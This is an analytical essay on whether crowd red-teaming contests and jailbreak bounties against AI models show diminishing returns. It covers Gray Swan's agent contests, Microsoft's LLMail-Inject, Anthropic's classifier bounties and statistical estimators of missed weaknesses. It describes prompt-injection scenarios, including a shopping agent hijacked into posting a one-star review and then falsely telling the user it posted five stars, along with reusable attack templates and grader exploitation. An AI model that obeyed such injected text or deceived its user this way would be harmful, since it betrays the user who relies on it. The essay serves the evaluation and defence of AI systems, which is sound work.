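The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". Any single version of a program contains a finite number of bugs, and searchers as productive as Mythos might find most of those that matter. But developers keep adding code to Firefox, and if Mythos stops finding bugs, that alone won't show that none are left, because the next model might find many more.

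### What to expect from a bounty on an AI model

If a bounty on a model behaves like one on software, finds should surge early. On the curve that Maillart and colleagues fitted, about a third of the first year's finds come in the first ten weeks, compared with a fifth if the rate were constant. The second year brings about half as many as the first. A programme that yields few finds after two months has therefore fallen short of the usual pattern, and the organiser should check whether people have stopped trying before concluding that the model is robust. The number of active participants and the hours they spend would help to distinguish the two explanations.

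Discoveries should also be **concentrated among a few people**. Most of those who sign up will probably report nothing valid, and the top 7% might find 30% to 40% of the distinct weaknesses. An organiser who admits only 20 people risks excluding all of these top performers. Doubling every reward would probably bring only about 10% to 20% more discoveries, but a large increase in rewards for the most serious failures could lead people to find many more of them.

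Finally, **finds should pick up again after a major change or when new participants arrive**. Maillart and colleagues advise companies to recruit people who have not yet taken part, publicise major updates and perhaps raise rewards temporarily after each update. For a model, a major change could be a new version, a new filter or access to new tools. If an organiser changes the model and the participants at the same time, it will be hard to tell which change led to the new finds. It would be more informative to have a fresh group attack the unchanged model first. If they quickly find new weaknesses, the earlier participants had run out of ideas while the model still had flaws.

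## Do red-teaming contests show diminishing returns?

The published results of red-teaming contests neither show diminishing returns nor rule them out. Organisers mostly report how many attacks succeeded, and that number can keep rising steadily after entrants have stopped finding anything new. Unlike the software in a bug bounty, the model usually stays unchanged until the contest ends, so a successful attack can work again with a few words changed.

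### The March 2026 contest

The best test so far is the indirect prompt injection contest described at the start, in which entrants used hidden text to hijack AI agents. Its results came out in March 2026. In one scenario, a user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The entrant had to make the assistant post a one-star review instead and tell the user it had posted the five-star one.

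*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. The scenarios covered agents that call software tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. An attack succeeded only if it satisfied both automated judges. The organisers asked companies that normally add protective filters to switch them off, so the results apply to the models alone, not the products people use.

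The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, total successes rose roughly linearly with attempts. Dziemian saw "no sign of a plateau" and concluded that more effort always produced more successes.

That is a fair description of the successes, but the organisers' chart doesn't show how many new weaknesses were found, and code review research predicts that contestants will find these more slowly over time.

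### Why successes can rise in a straight line

An entrant who keeps using a method that works 3% of the time will keep getting about 30 successes from every 1,000 attempts. If everyone only reused the methods they already had, a graph of total successes against total attempts would stay straight.

This has happened in an automated search. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) tested an AI agent with a version of Go-Explore, a search algorithm that saves promising positions and explores from them. As the search grew, successful attacks rose from 10 to 54, but making it five times larger added no new types of attack to the four already found. When a filter blocked three of those types, successes still rose from zero to 27, all of the fourth type. The types were broad, so the search may have found new variations within each one. Still, anyone who saw only the success count would have thought the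 larger search was discovering much more.

Several details suggest that entrants in the March contest also reused methods. The organisers left reworded attacks in the data because they saw no clear way to decide which attacks counted as the same. For three of the models, the line became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because entrants had found effective methods and started reusing them. For two others, sharp rises coincided with the discovery of templates that worked on many models. If people search independently for a fixed stock of weaknesses and don't improve with practice, the rate of new finds should only fall.

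The 13 models and 41 scenarios make at most 533 pairs. So at most one success in 16 could have been new, even in the weak sense of being the first against a particular model in a particular scenario.

Other things could have kept the line straight. The organisers released scenarios in waves, which gave entrants new targets with the easy attacks still available, and entrants probably got better with practice. A bend in the line would also have been ambiguous, because people who had beaten the easy targets may have moved on to harder ones, which would lower the success rate even if they still had plenty of new ideas.

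### Counting behaviours

Behaviour coverage counts each behaviour once, however many attacks produce it, which removes most of the repetition. The published coverage figures leave out four scenarios from a pilot round, so the maximum is 37. The table compares the most and least robust models, with the numbers of successes estimated from the rounded rates.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
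| Attempts | 12,000 | 19,600 |
| Success rate | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Successes | about 60 | about 1,670 |
| Behaviours elicited | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Successes per behaviour elicited | about 5 | about 45 |

Around 98% of the successful attacks on Gemini repeated a behaviour that somebody had already elicited from it. Measured by coverage, returns against Gemini fell to zero.

However, coverage is biased in the opposite direction from the number of successes. It has to level off because it can't exceed the number of behaviours on the list. Even if Gemini had 500 distinct weaknesses and entrants were finding new ones every day, its coverage would still have stopped at 37. Coverage can still rise only for the more robust models, and the organisers published each model's final coverage but not how it grew from one attempt to the next.

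In Gray Swan's earlier and larger contest, in March and April 2025, entrants elicited every behaviour from every model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. Some scenarios involved hidden text, as in the later contest, and in others the entrant talked to the agent directly. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, an average of about 64 for each pair of model and behaviour.

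Some entrants seem to have achieved every success that counted on their own. The main leaderboard counted one success per person for each behaviour on each model. Gray Swan (2025) lists the top five entrants with exactly 924 successes each, ranked by speed. That total equals 44 behaviours on 21 models, so they probably had a perfect score, though one model added late may not have counted. Even if all 22 models counted, each of the five achieved 95% of the possible successes.

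If each behaviour is counted as a defect, this contradicts the first prediction from code review, that one person finds a minority of the defects. The result isn't a complete surprise, since HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* reports that roughly a third of the more than 200 players in a separate contest solved every challenge, while many solved very little. An entrant in such a contest knows exactly what to aim for, gets immediate feedback and can try thousands of times, whereas a code reviewer usually reads the code once.

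But one weakness can produce many behaviours. In the 2025 contest, one attack template, with only the harmful request changed, elicited 58% of all the behaviours from Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% from each of two models by other companies. An entrant could therefore have covered most of the list by finding only a few weaknesses. Those five may have found nearly all of the models' weaknesses or only a small fraction, and we can't tell which from their identical scores.

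### Counting methods

The organisers of the March contest also tried to classify participants' methods. An AI model labelled each submission with up to eight strategies, producing more than 150,000 descriptions. An algorithm sorted these into nearly 1,000 clusters, which the organisers, with help from another model, reduced to 27 strategies, such as impersonating someone in authority or claiming an emergency.

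Whether returns diminish could depend entirely on which of those lists one uses. The 464 participants could easily try all 27 strategies in the first few days and then have nothing new to find. With 1,000 categories, new ones might keep appearing until the end of the contest. The organisers chose how far to condense the list, and the kind of algorithm they used needs somebody to set the number of clusters beforehand, so neither number is a natural fact about the models.

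The 27 strategy labels also explain little about why an attack worked. Nearly all the strategies had success rates between 3% and 4.3%, and the average attempt combined four of them. If the labels corresponded to real weaknesses, the success rates would probably differ more.

A second analysis found five groups of successful attacks, each based on a template that worked in at least three scenarios with very few changes. The largest group contained 63 attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. That group amounts to 63 discoveries if counted by success, 21 if counted by behaviour and one if counted by method.

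In each of the four groups of attacks that reached the most scenarios, one person had written every attack, and it was a different person each time. Nine people wrote the attacks in the fifth group. The analysis grouped attacks by wording, so attacks that one person built from the same template would end up together. Two people who exploited the same weakness in different words would end up in different groups, or in none. The result is therefore clearer evidence that individuals reused templates than that nobody else had found the same weaknesses, so it is only limited evidence that a few individuals make the discoveries that matter, as Reviewer F did at Lucent.

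Successes were concentrated too, much more than in software bounties. The 50 most active entrants, 11% of the total, made about 88% of the successful attacks, but they also made about 88% of all attempts, so their success rate was about the same as everyone else's. Unless they were also choosing harder targets, they contributed more mainly because they tried more. Counting the distinct methods each person used would show whether the most active entrants were also the most inventive.

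### A contest that blocked known attacks

If a contest stops accepting methods that people have already used, the remaining successes are better evidence of new discoveries. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which Microsoft did this. Entrants wrote an email to a fictional user whose AI assistant would read it, and tried to make the assistant send an email the user hadn't requested. They knew which defences they faced but couldn't see the assistant's replies.

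In the eight-week main phase, 621 people in 292 teams made 370,724 submissions, of which 3,018 (0.8%) succeeded. For a second phase, the organisers blocked the attacks they knew about and paraphrases of them, and 306 of 90,916 submissions (0.3%) succeeded.

The success rate fell by more than half, as we would expect if many of the earlier successes had reused methods. But the organisers also improved the defences at the same time. They updated one filter, rewrote the instructions for another and removed special characters from the emails. They also used only two of the original four kinds of mailbox. The blocklist may therefore have caused most of the fall or hardly any of it. The 306 successes are also hard to interpret, because some may have been old methods in wording that the blocklist didn't cover.

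The contest provides good evidence that people repeat themselves. Only 208,095 of about 462,000 submissions across both phases were unique, so more than half were exact copies of others. Some of this repetition was sensible, since a team might try the same email against several defences.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also measured how many submissions a team made before its first success. Against one commercial filter, successful teams averaged 157 submissions at the first level and 46 to 55 at each of the other three. The researchers think that teams carried over what they had learned, and the winning teams reported doing so. The averages are rough because teams varied enormously and the levels differed in difficulty. But if a method takes about 150 attempts to discover and a third as many to adapt, successes will come faster as the contest goes on, even if nobody discovers a second method.

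The scoring encouraged this, because a team that had beaten a level had no reason to look for a second way to beat it. Teams earned points for each level they solved, with more for early solutions and for levels that few other teams had solved. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) lists $10,000 in prizes, all for the top four teams.

### What would settle the question

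Testing for diminishing returns requires going through the successful attacks in order and counting how many introduced a new method. The hardest part is deciding when two attacks are the same. The closest equivalent to a software bug would be to treat two attacks as one weakness if a single fix would stop both, but testing that for thousands of attacks would take a lot of work. It is easier to have several people compare pairs of attacks without knowing who wrote them. Sorting the attacks into 27 categories could give the opposite answer from sorting them into 1,000, so the analysis should use several levels of strictness about what counts as the same attack.

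The next step is to plot the number of distinct methods against the number of attempts, separately for each model and each wave of scenarios. If the line is straight, the prediction of diminishing returns is wrong for contests of this size. If it flattens while successes keep rising, entrants were mostly reusing methods that had already been found.

Some research on automated red-teaming already keeps score in a similar way. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how many unique, validated weaknesses a search finds per unit of time, and how much they differ from known attacks. *ASPIRE* (2026) uses an index of diversity, the chance that two randomly chosen successes belong to different categories:

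D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … )

Each p is the share of successes in one category. If 90 of 100 successes use one method and ten use another, D is 0.18. If each method has 50, D is 0.5. A low D would quickly show that one template dominates a contest. But D barely changes when somebody finds a rare new method, so it can't replace a count of discoveries.

A plot against attempts still wouldn't show what each extra person adds, because the busiest 50 people made most of the attempts. For that, researchers could combine entrants into random groups, as Boodoo and colleagues did with designers, and see how many methods each group would have found. If m of the N entrants found a method, the chance that a random group of n people includes at least one of them is:

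1 − C(N − m, n) ÷ C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a group of a. The table applies this to a contest with 464 entrants, for two templates: one that a single person found and another that nine people found.

| People in the group | Found by one person | Found by nine people |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | 64% |
| 100 | 22% | 89% |
| 200 | 43% | 99% |
| 400 | 86% | over 99% |

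The right-hand column levels off quickly, the usual pattern of diminishing returns. The middle column doesn't level off, because doubling the group doubles the chance of including the one person who would find the method. Whether a bigger crowd keeps helping therefore depends on how many methods only one person would find.

If each of the four most widely effective templates in the March contest had a single finder, a random sample of 50 entrants would have had only an 11% chance of including the person who found the best one, which would be a strong argument for large contests. If other entrants had found the same weaknesses with differently worded templates, the right-hand column would be the better guide, and a much smaller contest would have done nearly as well.

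Few people have the data to check the March contest for diminishing returns. Dziemian says that the British and American government institutes for AI security receive the full data, while AI companies get attacks on their own models and on models with publicly available weights. The public gets 95 attacks, all on one model. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI, the American institute, says it will use the data, including submitted strategies, to advise on the design of future contests. Anyone could run the analysis on Microsoft's contest, since Abdelnabi and colleagues released every submission.

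### What contests pay for

The three contests with published totals had very different budgets, but in each the prize money worked out at a few dollars per success.

| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Prizes | Prizes per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, main phase (2024–25) | 621 | 370,724 | 3,018 | $10,000 | $3.31 |
| Gray Swan, agents (2025) | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | about 62,000 | $171,800 | $2.77 |
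| Gray Swan, hidden text (published 2026) | 464 | about 272,000 | 8,648 | $40,000 | $4.63 |

OpenAI's biology bounty, by contrast, offers $50,000 for a single discovery, a universal jailbreak, so a reworded copy should be worth nothing.

A contest may do little to reward novelty. In the 2025 contest, none of the money for attacks depended on using a new method. According to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, half of the money went to the people who beat the most combinations of model and behaviour. Another $45,000 was divided among individual successes, and $25,800 went to whoever was first to elicit all of a wave's behaviours from a model. New entrants could earn $5,000 between them. The last $10,000 was for harmless requests that a model wrongly refused, the only category in which the rules asked for finds that were "meaningfully distinct".

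Under those rules, an entrant with a good template does best by trying it on everything. That helps an organiser compare models, because each model faces the same strong attacks, but it is less useful to a developer who wants a list of different things to fix. Gray Swan also banned entrants from sharing successful attacks until 30 days after the contest. The ban made their searches more independent, but they couldn't know when they were rediscovering another entrant's attack.

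This problem is older than the current contests. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid most of their 324 crowdworkers for each set of five conversations with early chatbots. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks. Some used fill-in-the-blank templates, which let them finish more sets in less time. Anthropic staff, testing informally, found a successful type of attack missing from the crowd's data. The models were far weaker than today's, so the success rates are only of historical interest.

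Organisers could reward novelty by giving a large prize for the first use of a method and little or nothing for later uses. Someone would have to judge which attacks are new, and entrants would dispute the decisions. Contests often count successes instead, partly because a program can do that.

### Who takes part and what they look for

The big contests also attract a particular kind of person. In 2025, Gray Swan offered the top ten entrants fast-tracked job interviews at the company and at the UK's AI Security Institute, which appeal mainly to people who want to red-team for a living. Kahn reports that the Arena's community grew to about 15,000 members, and that Fredrikson thinks it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked hard to keep people interested. If it does shrink, a drop in the number of vulnerabilities found in later contests could be due to fewer participants just as easily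 as to safer models.

Contests also differ in the harms they cover, the attacks they allow and how long they last. The 2025 contest covered leaks of confidential information, agents that adopt harmful goals, prohibited content and prohibited actions. The March 2026 contest was narrower because it allowed only attacks delivered through hidden text. Feffer and colleagues found that the time allowed for red-teaming exercises ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Because designs vary this much, results from one contest may be a poor guide to results from another.

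The public exercise described earlier, which enrolled 457 people, had the broadest recruitment. It was a pilot by NIST, the US standards agency, under the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Kennedy and colleagues report that it ran online in September and October 2024, and that the organisers chose red-teamers for a second, in-person exercise from the 30 top scorers. The Lucent results support roughly this kind of selection.

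The ARIA harms were deliberately mundane. NIST (2025) used television spoilers to represent private or dangerous information, and made-up landmarks to represent false claims in general. An application could also fail by withholding harmless information the user was entitled to, which most contests don't count as a failure.

The published totals from NIST's ARIA pilot can't show whether returns diminish, because they don't separate the red-teamers' conversations from the rest or put them in order. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes tests of seven applications from five organisations, using preset questions, red-teaming and ordinary use. Annotators examined 508 conversations from all three approaches. In their final, calibrated judgements, they found that the application had broken its rules in 49 cases and kept them in 218, a failure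 rate of 18%. NIST also asked red-teamers how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked, so it could at least calculate how much individuals varied.

On NIST's risk scale of 0 to 10, a television guide scored higher in ordinary use (4.3) than in red-teaming (3.5). Annotators rated the two sets of conversations about equally, at 3.6 and 3.8, so the difference arose because ordinary users thought worse of the guide than the red-teamers did. This was only one application in a pilot, but it is another reason to think that a contest misses things that bother ordinary users.

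### The October 2026 contest

Gray Swan's newest contest could provide a better test. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it, and that Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November. The company does not appear to have published results as of early December.

The new contest offers seven and a half times the prize money of the March contest, which may attract people who would not have entered before, and it tests agents that are harder to attack. Both changes will make its overall success rate hard to compare with the earlier 3.2%. The weekly releases create the same difficulty as the waves did in March, because each new batch of scenarios brings more easy successes. Gray Swan could avoid this by reporting, for each scenario, how many new methods entrants found in the first days after its release and how many they found later.

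## What has been shown when a crowd finds nothing?

When a contest produces thousands of successes, we don't know how many of them were new. A bounty on a well-protected model can instead run for months and end with one success or none. That may mean the safeguards are strong, or only that the people who could have beaten them didn't try.

Ecologists and software testers have developed ways to estimate what a search has missed. All of them extrapolate from the searchers who took part, so they are reliable only if future attackers resemble the crowd.

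### Estimating the total from overlap

**Capture-recapture** began as a way to count wild animals. Biologists catch some deer, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch. If 40% of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about 40% of the population. In code review, each reviewer's list of defects serves as one catch:

total = (first reviewer's finds × second reviewer's finds) ÷ finds in common

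Suppose one reviewer finds ten defects, another finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The formula gives 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20 defects in all. The reviewers have found 14 between them, so about six remain unseen.

The formula assumes that both reviewers search for the same defects, that they work independently, and that every defect is equally easy to find. The table shows how the estimate changes when some of these assumptions fail. In each row, the code has 100 defects and each reviewer finds 30 of them on average.

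| Situation | Finds in common | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All defects equally easy to find | 9 | 100 |
| Half easy (55% chance), half hard (5%) | about 15 | 59 |
| Shared tips double the overlap | 18 | 50 |
| Each reviewer specialises (50% chance in one half, 10% in the other) | 5 | 180 |

When some defects are harder to find than others, code looks cleaner than it is. In the second row, the reviewers have found 45 defects and the formula estimates that only 14 remain, when 55 actually do. Changing the code between reviews can also ruin the estimate. If the author fixes the defects the first reviewer found before the second reviewer starts, the two reviewers' lists can't overlap.

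In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) tested the method on requirements documents with known defects. Professionals at a NASA centre had read the documents alone, and the researchers combined their results to simulate every possible team of a given size. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the six formulas they tried was accurate enough to use. With four or five, the best kind, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others, was typically off by 5% to 16%. Allowing for differences between inspectors helped little, perhaps because NASA's inspectors were all experienced, whereas a contest crowd is much more mixed.

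Porter and colleagues gave up on capture-recapture at Lucent partly because inspectors often found entirely different defects, which makes the formula divide by zero. This can easily happen by chance when there are few defects to find, so a lack of overlap doesn't necessarily mean that many remain hidden. If some code has eight defects and each of two reviewers has a 30% chance of finding each one, their lists will have nothing in common 47% of the time. A bounty that produces one or two jailbreaks provides just as little data for an estimate.

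### When every attempt fails

If nobody has found anything, there is no overlap to measure, but we can still limit how high the success rate might be. Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is approximately:

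p = 3 ÷ n

If 1,000 attempts in a row fail, for example, the success rate is probably below 0.3%. That may not be very reassuring, since a rate of 0.3% would produce 3,000 successes in a million attempts.

The 3/n rule holds only if n counts independent trials. Suppose 100 people each have one idea and try it 1,000 times. Counting all 100,000 attempts gives a limit of 0.003%. But if each idea either always works or never does, the crowd has run only 100 independent trials, and the limit is 3%, a thousand times higher.

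A crowd may also find nothing because none of its members is skilled enough. If one person in 200 can beat the safeguards, a random crowd of 100 has a 61% chance of including no one who can. Changing the filter reduces n, because failed attempts against the old filter count towards the limit for the new one only if the two are equally hard to beat.

Organisers could learn more from an empty result by planting weaknesses in a test version of the system. If entrants find nine of ten planted weaknesses but no real ones, that is much stronger evidence that few real ones exist than if they had found no planted ones either. Briand and colleagues credit Mills with proposing this for software in 1972. They also cite the objection that planted defects tend to be much easier to find than natural ones, which would make the crowd look better than it is.

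### How likely is the next find to be new?

When a crowd does find things, the repeats show how close it is to running out. The **Good-Turing estimate** uses the share of finds that have appeared only once:

chance that the next find is new ≈ finds seen only once ÷ all finds

If a contest collects 50 successful attacks that use 12 methods, and five of those methods appear only once, the estimated chance that the next successful attack uses a new method is 5 ÷ 50, or 10%. This is because an attack picked at random from the 50, had it arrived last, would have used a new method only if no other attack used the same one, which is true of five of the 50.

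If an entrant submitted another 450 reworded copies of a common attack, the estimate would fall to 1%, even though the crowd would be no closer to running out of ideas. The estimate also applies only to the next find by the same mix of people. A newcomer with a different background or a better tool may find something new on the first day, as Anthropic's models did when they searched Firefox.

Repairs, by contrast, tend to raise the estimate. In the stable releases of Chromium discussed earlier, 8.6% of flaws had more than one finder. If each of those had exactly two, the next report would have had an 84% chance of being new. But some flaws had only one finder because Google fixed them before anyone else could report them, so 84% is probably too high.

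*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts the method to searches that have found no vulnerabilities. When a fuzzer runs a program on random inputs, each input sends the program down some path through its code, whether or not it crashes. Böhme treats each path as a species and each input as an animal in a survey. If nearly every path has turned up several times, the next input is unlikely to follow a new one, and so unlikely to expose a new vulnerability. Böhme tested the method's estimates by running a popular fuzzer on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate, even though the fuzzer chooses inputs partly based on what worked before, which violates the assumption that inputs are independent.

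The Good-Turing idea also helps estimate the number of defects. *Sample coverage* is the chance that the next defect found will be one already seen. *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors* found that capture-recapture formulas based on sample coverage needed the fewest inspectors to give accurate estimates.

A bounty organiser could do something similar by sorting the failed attempts by approach. If many approaches appear only once, entrants are still coming up with new ideas and it is too early to conclude much from their failure. If they have been repeating the same few approaches for weeks, more time with the same people probably won't change the result.

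### Anthropic's invited programme and public challenge

Anthropic has published enough about its jailbreak bounties to try some of these calculations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme that tested a prototype of the company's filters. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one that got detailed answers to all ten of the programme's forbidden questions about weapons.

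Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a later public challenge, which ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight questions, all about chemical weapons. An automated grader gave entrants immediate feedback, whereas people in the invited programme mostly got one retry after learning which of their answers had passed.

| | Invited programme | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | two months | seven days |
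| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The numbers are too small to show that an open crowd does better than a selected one. None of the 183 invited participants succeeded, which by the 3/n rule is compatible with a success rate of up to 1.6% per person. In the public challenge, one in 339 participants succeeded, or 0.3%. If the invited participants had had the same success rate, there would still have been a 58% chance that all of them failed. That chance is 28% if the rate is calculated per hour of effort instead of per person.

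The target had also changed. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it impractical to deploy. Anthropic had since developed a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. A less restrictive filter could explain the one success just as well as a different crowd could.

The public challenge drew more than 300,000 chats over seven days. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. If successes were equally likely at any time, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would be only 0.7%. Participants were probably building on their own earlier progress, and Anthropic had added cash prizes on the third day, which may have increased their effort. Either way, an organiser who stopped on the fifth day and applied the 3/n rule to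 the number of chats would have been far too confident.

### What counts as nothing

Only one of those four successes counted as universal. Anthropic judged another borderline, partly because the entrant had fed the model parts of an answer, and ruled that the other two did not meet its guidelines. In the invited programme, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a fault that let some text through after the filter had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues attributed the fault to how the filter had been installed and did not count the report. That is fair in a test of the filter itself, but a real attacker could exploit a fault in any part of the system.

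As of June 2026, Anthropic still said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos (Willison, 2026). One jailbreak had prompted a response from the US government, but Anthropic described it as potentially "narrow, non-universal".

A count of zero can also hide many partial successes. The invited participants submitted 113 reports, and four of these drew answers with at least half the usual detail to even the hardest of the ten questions. Behaviour coverage was therefore 100%, although the programme found no universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues think the grader overrated the usefulness of many of these answers because entrants had learned to exploit it, for example with very long replies. No participant got fully detailed answers to more than six questions, even across several reports.

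### Testing four later systems

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports bounty results for four later versions of the filters. The "last-generation" system checked inputs and outputs separately. The "exchange" system read each reply together with the question. The "two-stage" system used a filter that needed little compute to flag suspicious conversations for a better filter, and the "production" system replaced that first filter with a check on the model's internal activity. A high-risk find is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

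| System | Queries | High-risk finds | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the production system as the most robust of the four. It had the lowest rate of high-risk finds per query, about a quarter of the last-generation rate. But if the two systems were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The absence of universal jailbreaks is even weaker evidence. At the last-generation rate, 198,000 queries would produce about one on average, and none 32% of the time.

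Better evidence comes from about 7,000 stored exchanges in which people had tried to get past earlier filters. A combination of filters like the one in the production system stopped more of these attacks than any single filter did. The comparison is fair because each filter faced the same attacks, but it can't show how people would adapt to the new system.

The result for the two-stage system looks much stronger. At the last-generation rate, entrants would have found about three universal jailbreaks in 569,000 queries, with only a 4% chance of finding none. Yet expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in this system. Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

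The 3/n rule put the success rate for bounty entrants below about one in 190,000 queries, which may well be right. But the experts had other skills and tools, so the bounty results were a poor guide to what they could do. This is the clearest case in the published data of a large crowd finding nothing when others could find something.

Many entrants may also have stopped too soon. The people who found the four universal jailbreaks in the last-generation system reported spending 27 hours on average, and the one universal jailbreak found in the exchange system took 100 hours. Participants in the public challenge averaged about 11 hours each, and those in the invited programme about 26. These figures come from different systems and partly from people's own reports, but they suggest that a crowd of casual entrants can spend thousands of hours in total without many of them searching long enough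 to succeed.

Results from different bounties are also hard to combine, because the filters are not the only thing that changes. An Anthropic bounty in 2025 tested updated filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by the production test, the model behind the filters was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think the choice of model matters much less than the choice of filter, but they also changed the questions and the reward structure for the two-stage test.

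### OpenAI's private bounty

Outsiders can't do any of these calculations for OpenAI's biology bounty. It began as a temporary test of GPT-5.5. In July 2026, OpenAI turned it into a continuing private programme that accepts applications at any time. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 on 27 July, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope. It said it would tell participating researchers about later changes, so the public may not know which model those researchers are attacking.

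The non-disclosure agreement keeps participants silent, and the announcement omits how many people have taken part, how often they have tried and whether anyone has won. Suppose OpenAI announced that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The upper limit on the success rate would be about 14% per person if 20 people had tried and 0.6% if 500 had, and outsiders couldn't tell which applied. If several people had won, outsiders would also need to know how many had found the same weakness to estimate how many other weaknesses remained.

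*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay written before the July change, describes a similar problem with OpenAI's general safety bounty. By then, the programme had rewarded six reports, and its average payout over the previous three months was $250. The essay suggests that OpenAI's systems were probably already quite robust, but it also considers that few people may have known about the bounty or that the company may have been accepting too few reports. OpenAI did not publish which reports it had accepted or rejected, so nobody outside the company could check.

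There are good reasons to keep working jailbreaks secret, especially in biology. But OpenAI could publish the number of participants, attempts, hours and distinct finds without revealing how any attack works. According to the essay, Anthropic's current bounty also requires a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic has published most of these figures for its own tests.

### Predicting success from a small sample

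Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, consider an attacker who keeps trying random variations of an attack until one works. They use the results of 100 attempts on each harmful request to predict how many of the requests the model would fulfil within 1,000 attempts each.

If a request fails in all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, by the 3/n rule. Treating the measured rate of zero as exact would wrongly imply that the request will never succeed. Even at a true rate of 0.3%, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once within 1,000 attempts.

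Feng and colleagues instead assume that success rates vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. They estimate the shape of the curve from all the requests together, then calculate:

share broken after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − share broken after n attempts) × (n ÷ N)^α

α describes the low end of the curve. If it is small, many requests almost never succeed, and extra attempts achieve little. For example, if 70% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 88% should succeed within 1,000.

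The researchers tested this on 159 requests with three automated attackers, two models and two judges. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. In one case, the true figure was 92.6%; their method predicted 89.4% and the obvious method predicted 77.2%. They also found that a test with few attempts can rank attacks wrongly. Against one model, a crude attack based on random changes did worse than a trained attacker on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th.

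The method assumes that attempts are independent, which fits a program making random changes better than a person who learns from each failure. It also needs some successes. If every request resisted all 100 attempts, the data would have no variation from which to estimate α, and the same is true of a bounty in which nobody succeeds.

### Learning from attempts that failed

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by measuring how close each failed attempt came to succeeding. A model's replies to the same query vary, so a query that seems to fail may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. Researchers who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each word can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer, even if it is one in a million.

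Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest chances. If p is the highest chance among n queries, Jones and colleagues found that −ln(−ln p) rises roughly linearly with ln n. They fitted the line to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extended it to a much larger number of queries.

Suppose the riskiest query in a typical hundred has a one in 100 million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest in a typical thousand has a one in 10,000 chance. As powers of ten, these chances are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴. On the fitted line, the exponent halves again with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the riskiest of 10,000 queries should produce the harmful answer one time in 100, and the riskiest of 100,000 one time in ten. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no harmful answer, but the probabilities for its riskiest queries could still have been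 used to predict this increase.

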